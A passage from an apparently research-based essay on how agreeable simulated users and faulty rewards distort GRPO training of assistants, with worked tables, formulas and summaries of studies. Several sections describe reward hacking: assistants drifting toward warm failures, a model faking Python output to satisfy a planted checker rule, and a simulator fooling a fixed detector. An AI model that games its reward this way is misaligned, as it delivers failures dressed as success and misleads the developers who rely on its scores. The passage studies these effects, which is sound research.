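Low sensitivity can be harmless too. If the ratings are only a third as far apart as they should be, their standard deviation also shrinks to a third, and dividing by it restores the original advantages. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, mentions one called Dr. GRPO. With that version, ratings a third as far apart produce advantages a third as large.

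Training can therefore work well or be useless when simulators inflate ratings by an average of a fifth of the scale, as in Zhou and colleagues' survey.

### When ratings reach the top of the scale

A simulator can't keep adding the same amount on a scale that ends at 5. Suppose it adds two points to every rating but never goes above 5:

| True rating | True advantage | Simulator's rating | Resulting advantage |
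|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.73 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 5 | +0.58 |
| 4 | +0.45 | 5 | +0.58 |
| 5 | +1.34 | 5 | +0.58 |

Training on the simulator's ratings pushes up the reply that real users rated 3 as strongly as the best reply, whereas training on real users' ratings would have made it less probable. The simulator's ratings are too high by 1.25 points on average here, compared with 2 points if the scale had no upper limit, so the smaller average error does more damage.

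If the true ratings are 3, 3, 4 and 5, all four become 5. Every rating then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the group. According to Gupta and Joshi, groups with identical rewards are common even when the rewards are correct, and a variant of GRPO called DAPO discards them.

Rounding can have the same effect as a ceiling. A simulator that would rate the four replies 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0 ranks them correctly, but if it must give whole numbers, it gives 4, 5, 5 and 5, as in the table. Averaging the ratings from several turns, as Naous and colleagues do, makes ties rarer but can't recover a distinction that the simulator doesn't make in any turn.

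A ceiling can also reverse the order of two habits. Suppose one habit always earns a true rating of 3, while another earns a 5 half the time and a 2 the other half. Real users rate the second habit higher on average, at 3.5 against 3. After the simulator adds its two points, up to the maximum of 5, the first habit always gets a 5 and the second averages 4.5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that such distortions can change which behaviour is best to learn.

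When ratings within a group still differ slightly, GRPO magnifies the difference. If seven of eight conversations get a 5 and one gets a 4, the 4 has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. This is useful if the 4 reflects a real fault, but if it was a chance fluctuation, GRPO pushes the assistant just as strongly away from a good reply.

#### Correct but uninformative rewards

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate two properties of a reward. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how much the reward varies across the answers an assistant is likely to give. They proved that low variance makes learning slow even if accuracy is perfect. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth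 doubles the bound.

In the ceiling example, variance falls from 1.25 to 0.19. Accuracy falls to 50%, because three of the six pairs become ties and Razin and colleagues' definition counts ties as errors. Their theorem assumes exact gradients and does not include GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can compensate for a narrow spread but not for ties or noise. They ran experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and report that the theory's implications hold for methods that learn from samples, such as GRPO.

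Reward variance depends on the assistant as well as the reward. A lenient simulator might work quite well for training a weak assistant, because the assistant's worst replies would still earn low ratings. The same simulator could become useless once the assistant's ordinary mistakes all earn a 5.

### Satisfied or not

The effect of a lenient simulator is easiest to calculate when each conversation ends with a yes or a no. Let p be the share of conversations in which the assistant succeeds. T is the share of those successes after which the simulated user is satisfied, and F is the false satisfaction rate. A satisfied user gives a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied one gives 0. Successes then contribute Tp to the average reward, and failures contribute F(1 − p):

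expected reward = Tp + F(1 − p) = F + (T − F)p

The F at the front is a constant, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, leaving T − F, the simulator's sensitivity to success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for programs that check answers to maths problems.

Now suppose that an assistant succeeds 60% of the time when it asks a clarifying question and 40% when it doesn't. Two simulators with different values of T and F would reward the habit as follows:

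| | Discerning simulator | Agreeable simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after a success (T) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Satisfied after a failure (F) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expected reward with the question | 0.610 | 0.908 |
| Expected reward without it | 0.440 | 0.872 |
| Gap | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Conversations needed of each kind | about 67 | about 600 |

The agreeable simulator recognises slightly more of the successes, but its gap is much smaller because it is also satisfied with most failures. The last row is the number of conversations needed for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. If the two expected rewards are a and b, this number is

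n = 4 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

A perfect record of success would require 48 conversations of each kind. The discerning simulator is therefore nearly as informative as that record, while the agreeable one requires about nine times as many conversations as the discerning one.

An earlier result gives a more pessimistic estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes faulty rewards with a table of the probabilities that each true reward is observed as each possible reward. For Q-learning, an older learning method, the paper shows how to correct the rewards using this table and gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed. With two outcomes, the bound is proportional to 1/(T − F)², which makes it about 22 times as high for the agreeable simulator as for the discerning one. The factor of nine is smaller because the agreeable simulator's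 rewards also vary less, which reduces chance differences.

#### Slower learning or none

For GRPO itself, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how much a success gains over a failure on average:

average advantage of successes − average advantage of failures = (T − F) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For an assistant that succeeds 60% of the time, the difference is 2.04 with perfect rewards, 1.74 with the discerning simulator and 0.62 with the agreeable one. The agreeable simulator's ratings still favour success, but only about a third as strongly as the discerning simulator's.

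In Rad and colleagues' model, the outcome depends only on the sign of T − F. If T − F is positive, the assistant becomes as good as it would with perfect rewards, but takes longer. If it is zero, the assistant drifts without improving, and if it is negative, the assistant gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs and corrupting its rewards to different degrees. As predicted, the change from improving to getting worse occurred at zero.

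But training is usually short enough that speed matters. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of these experiments, the score was 20.8 with correct rewards. At a T − F of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors rejected good programs and 14.6 when most accepted bad ones. That is a bad sign for agreeable simulators, which mostly err by accepting bad work. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests a possible reason, which is that when an assistant fails most of the time, errors in rating failures add more noise than errors in rating successes. Agreeableness would then do the most harm on difficult tasks.

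Other experiments in the survey show how much the result depends on the model. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. This makes T − F equal to 0.2 on average, close to the agreeable simulator's 0.18. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30%, although T − F was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

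If T and F are equal, an assistant can still learn something other than how to succeed. The human panel in Bodhwani and colleagues' study, for example, was satisfied with failures as often as with successes. An assistant trained on such ratings would get no extra reward for completing tasks, but it would still learn whatever pleased the panel, such as a reassuring manner.

#### Why subtracting the inflation doesn't help

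A developer who knows T and F could try to correct each reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − F) ÷ (T − F)

On average, this correction gives 1 for successes and 0 for failures. For the agreeable simulator, a satisfied user would count as 1.11 and a dissatisfied one as −4.44. But GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which completely undoes the correction. If seven of eight users are satisfied, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by passing their corrected values to the update without normalising them again.

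Even then, the correction doesn't identify which satisfied users had a failed conversation. It restores the right average but makes individual rewards noisier, especially when T and F are close.

#### The assumption behind the formula

All of this assumes that T and F are the same for every conversation. The simulated user's satisfaction can depend on whether the assistant succeeded, but not on how it wrote, what the task was or how the conversation went. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it can fail, for instance because certain stock phrases make a language model more likely to accept a wrong answer.

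This assumption is doubtful for simulated users. Their satisfaction may depend on the assistant's manners as well as its results, and some failures are easier to notice than others. The rates may also shift as an assistant improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that checked answers without a reference solution rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from the strongest. In the notation above, F rose from 0.32 to 0.83 even though the checker was the same.

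### When the simulator favours the wrong behaviour

Inflation becomes more dangerous if some behaviour attracts more of it than others. Suppose an assistant sometimes solves the problem curtly and sometimes fails warmly, and that ratings run from 0 to 1:

| | True rating | Inflation | Simulator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt success | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Warm failure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The simulator rates both replies too highly, by 0.25 on average. If it had added 0.25 to each, the curt success would be rated 0.85 and the warm failure 0.65, so the curt success would still be rated higher. Instead, it adds 0.3 more to the warm failure than to the curt success, which exceeds the 0.2 difference between their true ratings. The warm failure is therefore rated higher, and training moves the assistant towards failing warmly. More generally, the order of two replies reverses whenever the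 worse one's inflation exceeds the better one's by more than the difference between their true ratings.

Training on more conversations reinforces the worse behaviour here. More conversations help when T − F is small but positive, because the assistant eventually learns which behaviour is better.

An algorithm also cannot recover the true order from the ratings alone. Wang, Liu and Li cite an earlier theorem that any learner can be misled if nothing is known about how its rewards are wrong. To find out that the simulator overvalues warmth, a developer would need outside evidence, such as ratings from real users or a check of the result.

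Simulators' errors do seem to be uneven. Chen's simulated parents, for example, exaggerated interest much more for customers who never paid than for customers who did. This was interest in buying, not a rating, but a sales agent whose reward depended on expressed interest would get too much reward for conversations that weren't leading to a sale.

### From baseline bias to exploitation

The simulator's errors about the curt and warm replies exist before training begins, so they are baseline bias. Training can go wrong even if the assistant never discovers or understands these errors. If it sometimes produces both kinds of reply, the first update already makes the warm failure more probable, and exploitation begins with that shift.

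Suppose that 20% of the assistant's conversations are warm failures at first and 90% are after training, and that all the rest are curt successes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's average rating | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| True average rating | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The simulator rates each kind of reply the same in both columns. The gap grows by 0.21 only because the assistant now produces more of the kinds of reply that the simulator overrates. In this example, that increase comes from exploitation, and the remaining 0.16 is baseline bias. A developer who sees only the simulator's ratings would conclude that the assistant had improved.

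By contrast, ceilings and low sensitivity can spoil training without any exploitation. If every reply gets a 5, the assistant doesn't learn to favour any behaviour, so its conversations are no more misleading after training than before.

A rising false satisfaction rate doesn't prove exploitation either. For example, 100 conversations might include 40 obvious failures, 10 of which satisfy the simulator, and 10 subtle failures, 9 of which satisfy it. The false satisfaction rate is then 19 out of 50, or 38%. If training removes all the obvious failures and leaves the subtle ones, the rate rises to 90%, even though the assistant has improved and the number of failures that satisfy the simulator has fallen from 19 to 9. The number of such failures among all conversations is therefore a better warning sign than their share of the failures.

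#### What happens when researchers plant an error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested when training amplifies a faulty reward. They trained two language models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, using a checker that had access to the right answers, and then built particular errors into the checker.

Random errors by the checker mostly slowed the models' learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Errors in which the checker accepted wrong answers were more harmful. In one version, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report success rates of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

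The two words had such different effects because each came with a different habit. The model opened with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output, so training rewarded it for not calculating.

Egashira and colleagues call the relevant quantity conditional advantage. To calculate it, they take all the answers that contain a phrase and average the advantages that an accurate checker would have given them. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than others to the same question. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended on this value and on how common the phrase was before training:

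| | Phrase goes with better answers | Phrase goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Progress stops early | Performance collapses |
| Rare at the start | Phrase spreads, then progress stops early | Phrase usually dies out |

Once nearly every answer contains the phrase, the checker accepts nearly all of them. The differences between their scores disappear and progress stops early, as it does in a group where everyone gives a 5. A checker that instead accepted roughly correct answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of training.

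The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much harm it did. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of wrong answers the checker accepted to those on one side of the correct answer. The narrower checker made strictly fewer errors at the start but did more harm than the original, probably because it pushed the models to estimate consistently too high or too low.

Using the accurate checker for rewards in one of every ten steps turned most of the early stops into delays. In the case that ended in collapse, this only slowed the decline, and the researchers had to use the accurate checker in every second step to prevent it.

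If simulated users behave like these checkers, an exaggerated preference for warmth would more often end an assistant's improvement early than make its performance collapse, because assistants are already polite and polite replies are often good ones. The comparison is loose, because a simulated user's preference for warmth is weaker than a rule that accepts every answer containing a particular word, and success in a conversation is harder to judge than the answer to a sum.

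Training doesn't amplify every error of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tasks with naturally weak tests that let some bad programs pass. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training, and performance on a separate evaluation stayed within a margin fixed in advance. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on certain tasks. Average results can therefore look acceptable even when the assistant is rewarded for failing on a group of tasks.

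### Bonuses that grow with every turn

A constant cancels only if every conversation receives it the same number of times. If the simulator scores each turn and the algorithm adds up the scores, longer conversations collect more of the bonus. Take one conversation that solves a problem in two turns and another that annoys the user for three turns before solving it:

| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
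|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| True total | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total with 0.8 added per turn | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Average with 0.8 added per turn | 1.3 | 0.675 |

The simulator adds the same bonus to every turn, so it still ranks the turns within each conversation correctly, but training would favour the longer conversation. With these scores, the order of the two conversations reverses once the bonus exceeds 0.75 per turn. A penalty for each turn, like the 0.1 points in the 2016 database-search system, would reduce the net bonus to 0.7 and restore the right order, but only because the original bonus is so close to 0.75.

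The same problem can arise without an explicit sum. In *RLVER*, the reward is the user's final emotion score, which reflects all the changes made during the conversation. If the simulator raised the score by three points too many after each reply, a ten-reply conversation would end 30 points too high and a four-reply conversation only 12, unless the score reached its maximum of 100 first.

Averaging the turns removes a constant bonus but can reward the assistant for adding pleasant, pointless exchanges. A conversation with ratings of 2 and 5 averages 3.5, and adding an exchange rated 5 raises the average to 4. Naous and colleagues' loop avoids both problems because every conversation contains three replies.

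### Cut-offs and filters

Even uniform inflation does harm if a developer applies a fixed cut-off before comparing the conversations. Suppose four replies have true ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a rating of at least 4 counts as satisfied. Two replies qualify. If the simulator adds one point to each rating, the reply with a true rating of 3 also qualifies, and its advantage changes from −1 to +0.58. GRPO doesn't prevent this because it subtracts the mean after the cut-off has turned the ratings into yes or no.

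Raising the cut-off to 5 would solve the problem in this case, but not if the simulator added two points. The reply that deserved a 3 would then get the same rating as the one that deserved a 5, so no cut-off could separate them.

The simulator can also cut the conversation short itself. The role-playing simulators that Suh and colleagues describe may end the chat once they judge the solution satisfactory. If they judge too generously, the chat ends before the assistant's mistake has any consequences, and it never includes the complaint a real user would have come back to make.

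Developers also use ratings to select training data. They might keep only the conversations with satisfied users and train the assistant to imitate them. The share of real successes among the conversations they keep is

Tp ÷ [Tp + F(1 − p)]

If an assistant succeeds 40% of the time, filtering its conversations with the discerning simulator from the earlier table would raise the share of successes among those kept for training to 86%. The agreeable simulator would raise it only to 45%, so more than half of the examples would teach the assistant to repeat a failure. Filtering with the agreeable simulator would also keep 87% of the conversations instead of 44%, and a developer could easily mistake the larger set for a better one. Keeping the top quarter of conversations for each task, rather than all those above a fixed rating, would at least prevent uniform inflation from affecting the selection.

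DAPO also filters training data by discarding groups with identical rewards. At the same success rate, and assuming the eight conversations in a group are independent, the agreeable simulator would be satisfied with all eight in about 33% of groups, compared with well under 1% for the discerning one. If the simulator never lowers its rating for some kinds of failure, DAPO is most likely to drop the tasks on which those failures occur.

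### Satisfaction as one reward among several

A developer may combine satisfaction with other goals, such as speed, safety or a check of the result. If the algorithm adds these rewards together, uniform inflation still cancels out, but low sensitivity no longer does, because it changes how much satisfaction counts relative to the other goals.

In the example of the nurse's cover letter, the real user rated the bad letter 2 and the good one 5, while the simulated user gave them 4 and 5. Suppose the developer also awards 1.5 points for finishing without a clarifying question, and the assistant needs such a question to get the letter right:

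| | Bad letter, no question | Good letter, after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Real rating plus speed bonus | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Simulated rating plus speed bonus | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The simulator still rates the good letter higher, but the difference is too small to outweigh the bonus, so the assistant learns to skip the question. A weight that a developer chose using real ratings can therefore be wrong for simulated ones.

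*Decomposer* (2026), a paper about turning music notation into programs, describes how the rewards that vary most can dominate the total when an algorithm adds several rewards before normalising them. A compressed satisfaction score varies little, so it is likely to have little influence on the total. A very noisy satisfaction score may instead outweigh a more reliable check.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. This would give the simulator's narrow preference for the good letter the same weight as the real user's strong one. In a group with just these two conversations, satisfaction and speed would each contribute +1 to one letter and −1 to the other, so the letters would tie at equal weights, and the good letter would win only if the developer gave satisfaction more weight. Separate normalisation also magnifies chance differences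 in a satisfaction score that hardly varies, and it can't restore distinctions lost when ratings reach the top of the scale.

Normalisation may not remove a bonus for longer conversations either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to support caregivers, notes that its version of GDPO combines the rewards from all turns into one score before normalising. If it adds them, a constant bonus per turn would still favour longer conversations after normalisation.

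Training also balances satisfaction against a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, compressed ratings weaken the updates from satisfaction but leave the penalty unchanged. The assistant may then settle closer to where it began, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi report that when training includes such a penalty, random errors can lower final accuracy rather than just slow learning.

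### Frustrated users the assistant never meets

Agreeable simulators can also affect training through what they write. An assistant learns to deal with an annoyed user only if some simulated users get annoyed. If the simulated customer always offers an email address when the agent can't find an account, the agent never has to learn to ask for one.

Naous and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real criticism gives an idea of how many such moments a simulator might leave out. Four of the prompted simulators caught the following shares of the real complaints:

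| Prompted simulator | Share of real complaints reproduced |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 51% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% |

The smallest of these also served as a role-playing simulator in their training experiments. When these simulators complained, the real user had nearly always complained too, so false complaints did not make up for the missing ones. The trained simulators also missed many complaints. The version of the smallest Gemma model that only wrote messages reproduced 59% of the real users' complaints, more than the prompted version did.

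A rough calculation shows what this could mean for GRPO. Real users complained in about 14% of their follow-up messages in WildChat. A simulator that reproduced 42% of those complaints and added none of its own would complain in about 6%. With eight conversations per group and two follow-up messages in each, about 9% of groups would contain no complaint at the real rate, compared with 38% at the simulator's rate. The calculation assumes that complaints are independent, but they cluster in difficult tasks and in conversations that have already gone wrong.

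The assistant can't learn which response to a complaint works best from a group without complaints. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training can make a good answer more common only if the assistant produces it at least occasionally. If the assistant has never had to repair a conversation, training has no successful repairs to reinforce.

A better rating system would not give the assistant more experience with users who complain. Even if a judge scored every conversation exactly as a real user would, it could only compare the conversations that took place, and the simulated users would have complained in too few of them.

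## Can simulated users be made harder to please?

The easiest remedy for an agreeable simulator is to tell it to be less agreeable. It may then only sound more demanding, or it may lower all its ratings, which has no effect on GRPO training if every conversation in a group loses the same amount. For training, it would be more useful to make the simulator's ratings fall further when the assistant does worse, or to make it agree more with real users about which conversations went well. Most attempts so far have measured tone or average rating.

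### Prompting for a more difficult user

Zhou and colleagues turned their own findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini. It asked the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the benchmark's usual prompt on 50 τ-bench tasks:

| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
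|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional or frustrated language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulated customer became less polite and held back more information, but it also hedged too much and, despite the instruction, sounded frustrated less often. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

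Two parts of that index account for nearly all of the fall. The gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its rate with people, averaged over levels of task difficulty, widened from 18 to 29 percentage points. The score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, but this overstates the change. About 10 of those 23.5 points come from emotional language falling from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages, a difference that can only be a few messages in 50 short conversations.

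Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is too small to show that prompting doesn't work. They also don't report whether the new prompt changed the customer's survey ratings, so we can't tell how it would affect a reward.

Chen tried a narrower instruction. The simulated parent's new prompt allowed it to be uninterested, give perfunctory answers, get impatient, avoid the subject or not respond. Chen tested this on 200 of the matchmaking conversations, measuring how much closer to buying the simulated parents sounded than the real ones, in stages:

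| | Usual prompt | With permission to be uninterested |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Eventual buyers | +0.09 | −0.19 |
| Average of the sample | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| Non-buyers minus buyers | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The average bias shrank about fivefold, but the contrast between the two groups hardly changed, going from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which users should be, so the error moved from non-buyers to buyers.

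Chen's target of zero contrast seems too strict a test of the instruction. Even a perfect simulator would leave some contrast, because it would lack information such as whether a family has the money. If we weight the groups by how many customers really paid, the instruction reduced the average error from about 0.3 of a stage to 0.02, so it corrected the level almost completely.

However, the instruction lowered interest by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.30 and 0.28 of a stage), so there is little sign that it did more than lower interest overall. Training a sales agent would require simulated parents who respond less eagerly to pitches in particular, but Chen reports reactions to pitches only for the usual prompt.

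Other prompts have also had mixed results. Telling Huang's simulator to react to whether the assistant agreed with it brought its sensitivity to agreement close to that of real users. But ConvApparel's role-playing shopper stayed patient even though its prompt allowed it to leave if annoyed.

### Training a simulator to form an opinion

Fine-tuning on real users' messages gives a simulator examples of how people complain but not of how they rate, and sounding more human doesn't make up for this. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to act as users or behave more like people gave ratings that differed from the participants' survey ratings by 27% to 38% of the scale. The difference was 22% to 28% for the twelve general-purpose models in the main results.

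Naous and colleagues tried to supply the missing ratings. Their starting point is that a dissatisfied user often just rewords the request, so the opinion behind the message never appears in the chat log. They therefore had their simulators write a private evaluation, which they call a latent evaluation state, before each message. The method works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a real conversation, including the message the user sent next, and infers what the user thought of the assistant's last reply.
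2. It records this as a private thought in the first person, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and, unless the reaction is neutral, a summary of two to five words.
3. A base model learns to produce this evaluation and then the user's real message, given the user's goal and the conversation so far.
4. In a new conversation, the simulator has no future message to look at. It reads the assistant's reply, writes its own evaluation, and then writes a message that follows from it.

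If c is the conversation so far, z the evaluation and u the next message, the simulator models

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

The rating thus helps determine the message. In the paper's example, a user wants a browser extension that connects to a web app, and the assistant replies that it has no access to the interface. The simulator privately notes that the assistant misunderstood, gives a 2, and writes only "try something different". Later, after the assistant provides some useful instructions, the simulator gives a 5, but its message is just another request, with no thanks.

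The labelling prompt limits the private thought to things a person could notice at a glance, such as length, format or a missing part. This is realistic, but such a user would also be content with an order the agent had silently failed to change.

#### Do the ratings match those of real people?

Naous and colleagues tested this on SimulatorArena, a collection of 909 conversations in which people solved maths problems or wrote documents with an assistant and then rated its performance. The simulators rated each of the assistant's replies, and the researchers correlated the average with the person's rating:

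| Model | Prompted | Trained with evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.253 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.240 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.339 | 0.386 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models in each family but not for the largest. Among the Gemma models, almost all of the improvement came from document writing, where the smallest model's score rose from 0.073 to 0.273.

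All six trained simulators ended up between 0.38 and 0.40, whatever their size or family, so something other than the model's capability seems to limit them. It could be the training labels, the averaging over turns, or noise in the human ratings. Gemini's own performance on these conversations would help to separate these explanations, but Naous and colleagues don't report it.

The labels are an obvious possible cause, because they came from Gemini rather than from users. About 85% of the reactions were neutral, so Gemini had to base those ratings mostly on its own opinion of the reply. If Gemini overrated replies that users disliked without saying so, the simulators learned to do the same. The correlations also rose slightly on held-out WildChat conversations, but Gemini supplied the "real" ratings there too, so that test only measures how well a simulator imitates Gemini. SimulatorArena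 is much better evidence because people supplied its ratings.

Even so, a correlation can't show whether a simulator is lenient, because adding a point to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. The paper doesn't compare the simulators' average ratings with people's. The correlations are also calculated across conversations about different problems, whereas GRPO depends on correctly ranking several attempts at the same problem.

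#### Complaints after training

The number of complaints gives some evidence about level. On the held-out conversations, the published figures imply how often each simulator complained compared with the real users at the same points:

| Complaints per 100 by real users | Prompted | Trained on messages only | Trained with evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 46 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 65 | 66 | 60 |
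| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 191 | 67 | 56 |

Every trained simulator still complained too little. Training did not meaningfully improve the largest Gemma model, and adding evaluations slightly reduced its number of complaints. Naous and colleagues suggest that thinking first makes a simulator more cautious about criticising.

The prompted Qwen model is an exception to the usual agreeableness, since it complained almost twice as often as people. But only 38% of its complaints came at points where the real user had complained, and real users complained at 37% of all these points, so its timing was about as good as chance. After training with evaluations, 99% of its complaints came where the real user had complained. Training made this simulator both much easier to please and much more realistic. The same model, Gemini, labelled both the real and the simulated complaints, so the 99% deserves some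 suspicion, but the difference from 38% is too large to dismiss.

The private thought may not be necessary for a good reward. A 12-billion-parameter version that wrote only a rating before each message matched real users' complaints better than the full version did (76.4 against 73.0 on a 100-point score). It also matched Gemini's ratings slightly better, though its messages were less like real ones. The user's goal mattered more. Without it, the smallest model's score for complaints fell from 69.3 to 58.5, presumably because a simulated user without a goal can't tell what is missing.

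### Rewarding a simulator for realism

A developer could also train the simulator itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for expressing dissatisfaction at the right moments. Two recent systems train simulators with reinforcement learning, but for other purposes.

In *MUSE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese-language simulator with a reward for sounding human, staying consistent with a user profile and fitting the conversation so far. The simulator beat GPT-4o on all of their measures, but none of these compares its satisfaction or complaints with those of real users.

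Their method for writing profiles can make a simulator too agreeable. A model drafts a profile from a real conversation, simulates the user, compares the result with the original, and revises the profile. In the published example, a lawyer wants scripts for promotional videos. The final profile tells the simulator to criticise a script if it is generic, but it also lays out five stages of conversation, ending with "Express satisfaction". The transcript printed beside it ends with the lawyer asking for another script and showing no sign of satisfaction. Since the reward favours consistency with the profile, a simulator could earn it by expressing satisfaction at the end, whatever the assistant delivered.

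Gul and colleagues rewarded their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying all of the user's requirements, passing as human, and ending the conversation at the right time. They gave it no reward if it copied text or took on the assistant's role. By their criteria, which do not include dissatisfaction, 46.2% of its conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

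Two of the rewards may even work against making the simulator harder to please. The simulator gets a small bonus for ending the conversation once it has stated every requirement and an equal penalty for ending it sooner, so a simulated user who gives up after two useless answers would lose reward. The detector that checks whether the simulator passes as human also isn't given the assistant's messages, so "perfect, thanks" looks just as human after a bad answer as after a good one. Gul and colleagues had found that a detector given both sides could always identify the simulated conversations, because the assistants in the real ones wrote in a different style.

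The study's closest measure of dissatisfaction is repetition. About 33% of UserLM-2.0's messages only repeated information it had already given, nearly the same share as for real users. People often repeat themselves because the assistant ignored them the first time. But the study doesn't check what the assistant did before each repetition, so the simulator may be repeating itself at the wrong moments.

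The same experiments suggest that a simulator rewarded for complaining might settle on one stock complaint if the judge of dissatisfaction is fixed. When a simulator was rewarded for sounding human to a fixed detector, it learned within 75 steps to write much longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled that detector but little else. It passed as human in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a version with no reward for sounding human. Retraining the detector every 25 steps mostly solved the problem.

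### Correcting the score from outside

A developer could adjust the simulator's ratings without changing the simulator itself. The simplest way is to collect some human ratings, find the average human rating for each score the simulator gives, and replace the score with that average.

Suppose the simulator gives 100 conversations a 5, while real users give 60 of them a 5 and the other 40 a 2. Correcting the simulator's 5s to match the real average gives all 100 a 3.8, so the good and bad conversations still get the same score. If a correction keeps the simulator's scores in the same order, it can't change which of two conversations GRPO rewards more, only how much more. The correction can also go out of date. If training changes the mix to 20 good and 80 bad conversations, the corrected rating is still 3.8, while real users would now average 2.6.

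Bodhwani and colleagues tried a correction of this kind for the six personalities of their simulated customers. They used human ratings to estimate a separate bias for each personality and reweighted the scores accordingly. On the data they used for fitting, the correction raised their measure of validity from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left out one personality at a time and tested the correction on it, validity was 0.68, lower than with no correction.

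This test is demanding because it applies the correction to a kind of customer for whom there was no human data. The correction might have worked better on new conversations with familiar personalities, but developers usually want a correction for cases that people haven't rated.

Pooling several judges didn't help either. Averaging four models' scores ranked the less successful of two similar agents higher in 27 of 87 cases, as often as the best single judge did, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Leaving agents unranked when their scores differed by less than the sampling noise cut the error rate from 31% to 14.8% among the pairs that remained. The equivalent in training would be to ignore small score differences within a group, which GRPO does not do.

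#### Showing the judge what happened

Giving the judge more evidence worked better than adjusting its scores. Bodhwani and colleagues' main judge could see the agent's actions in the database. Their reported counts imply that it approved about 20% of failed conversations and 53% of successful ones, a difference (T − F) of about 0.33. The difference was zero for the human panel, which saw only the messages and rated a different sample.

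The judge's average score also fell from 0.54 for the good set-ups to 0.21 for the ones that Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately degraded, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the satisfaction ratings stayed nearly flat.

Such a judge is harder to please, since it rejected nearly half of the successes. Its instructions to consider more than the result may explain some of these rejections. But its score is no longer a prediction of how the customer will feel, and the judge can't make the simulated customer complain when something goes wrong. A developer who wants all of this would need a more realistic simulator for the conversation, a check of the result, and a separate estimate of satisfaction.

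### An audit before training

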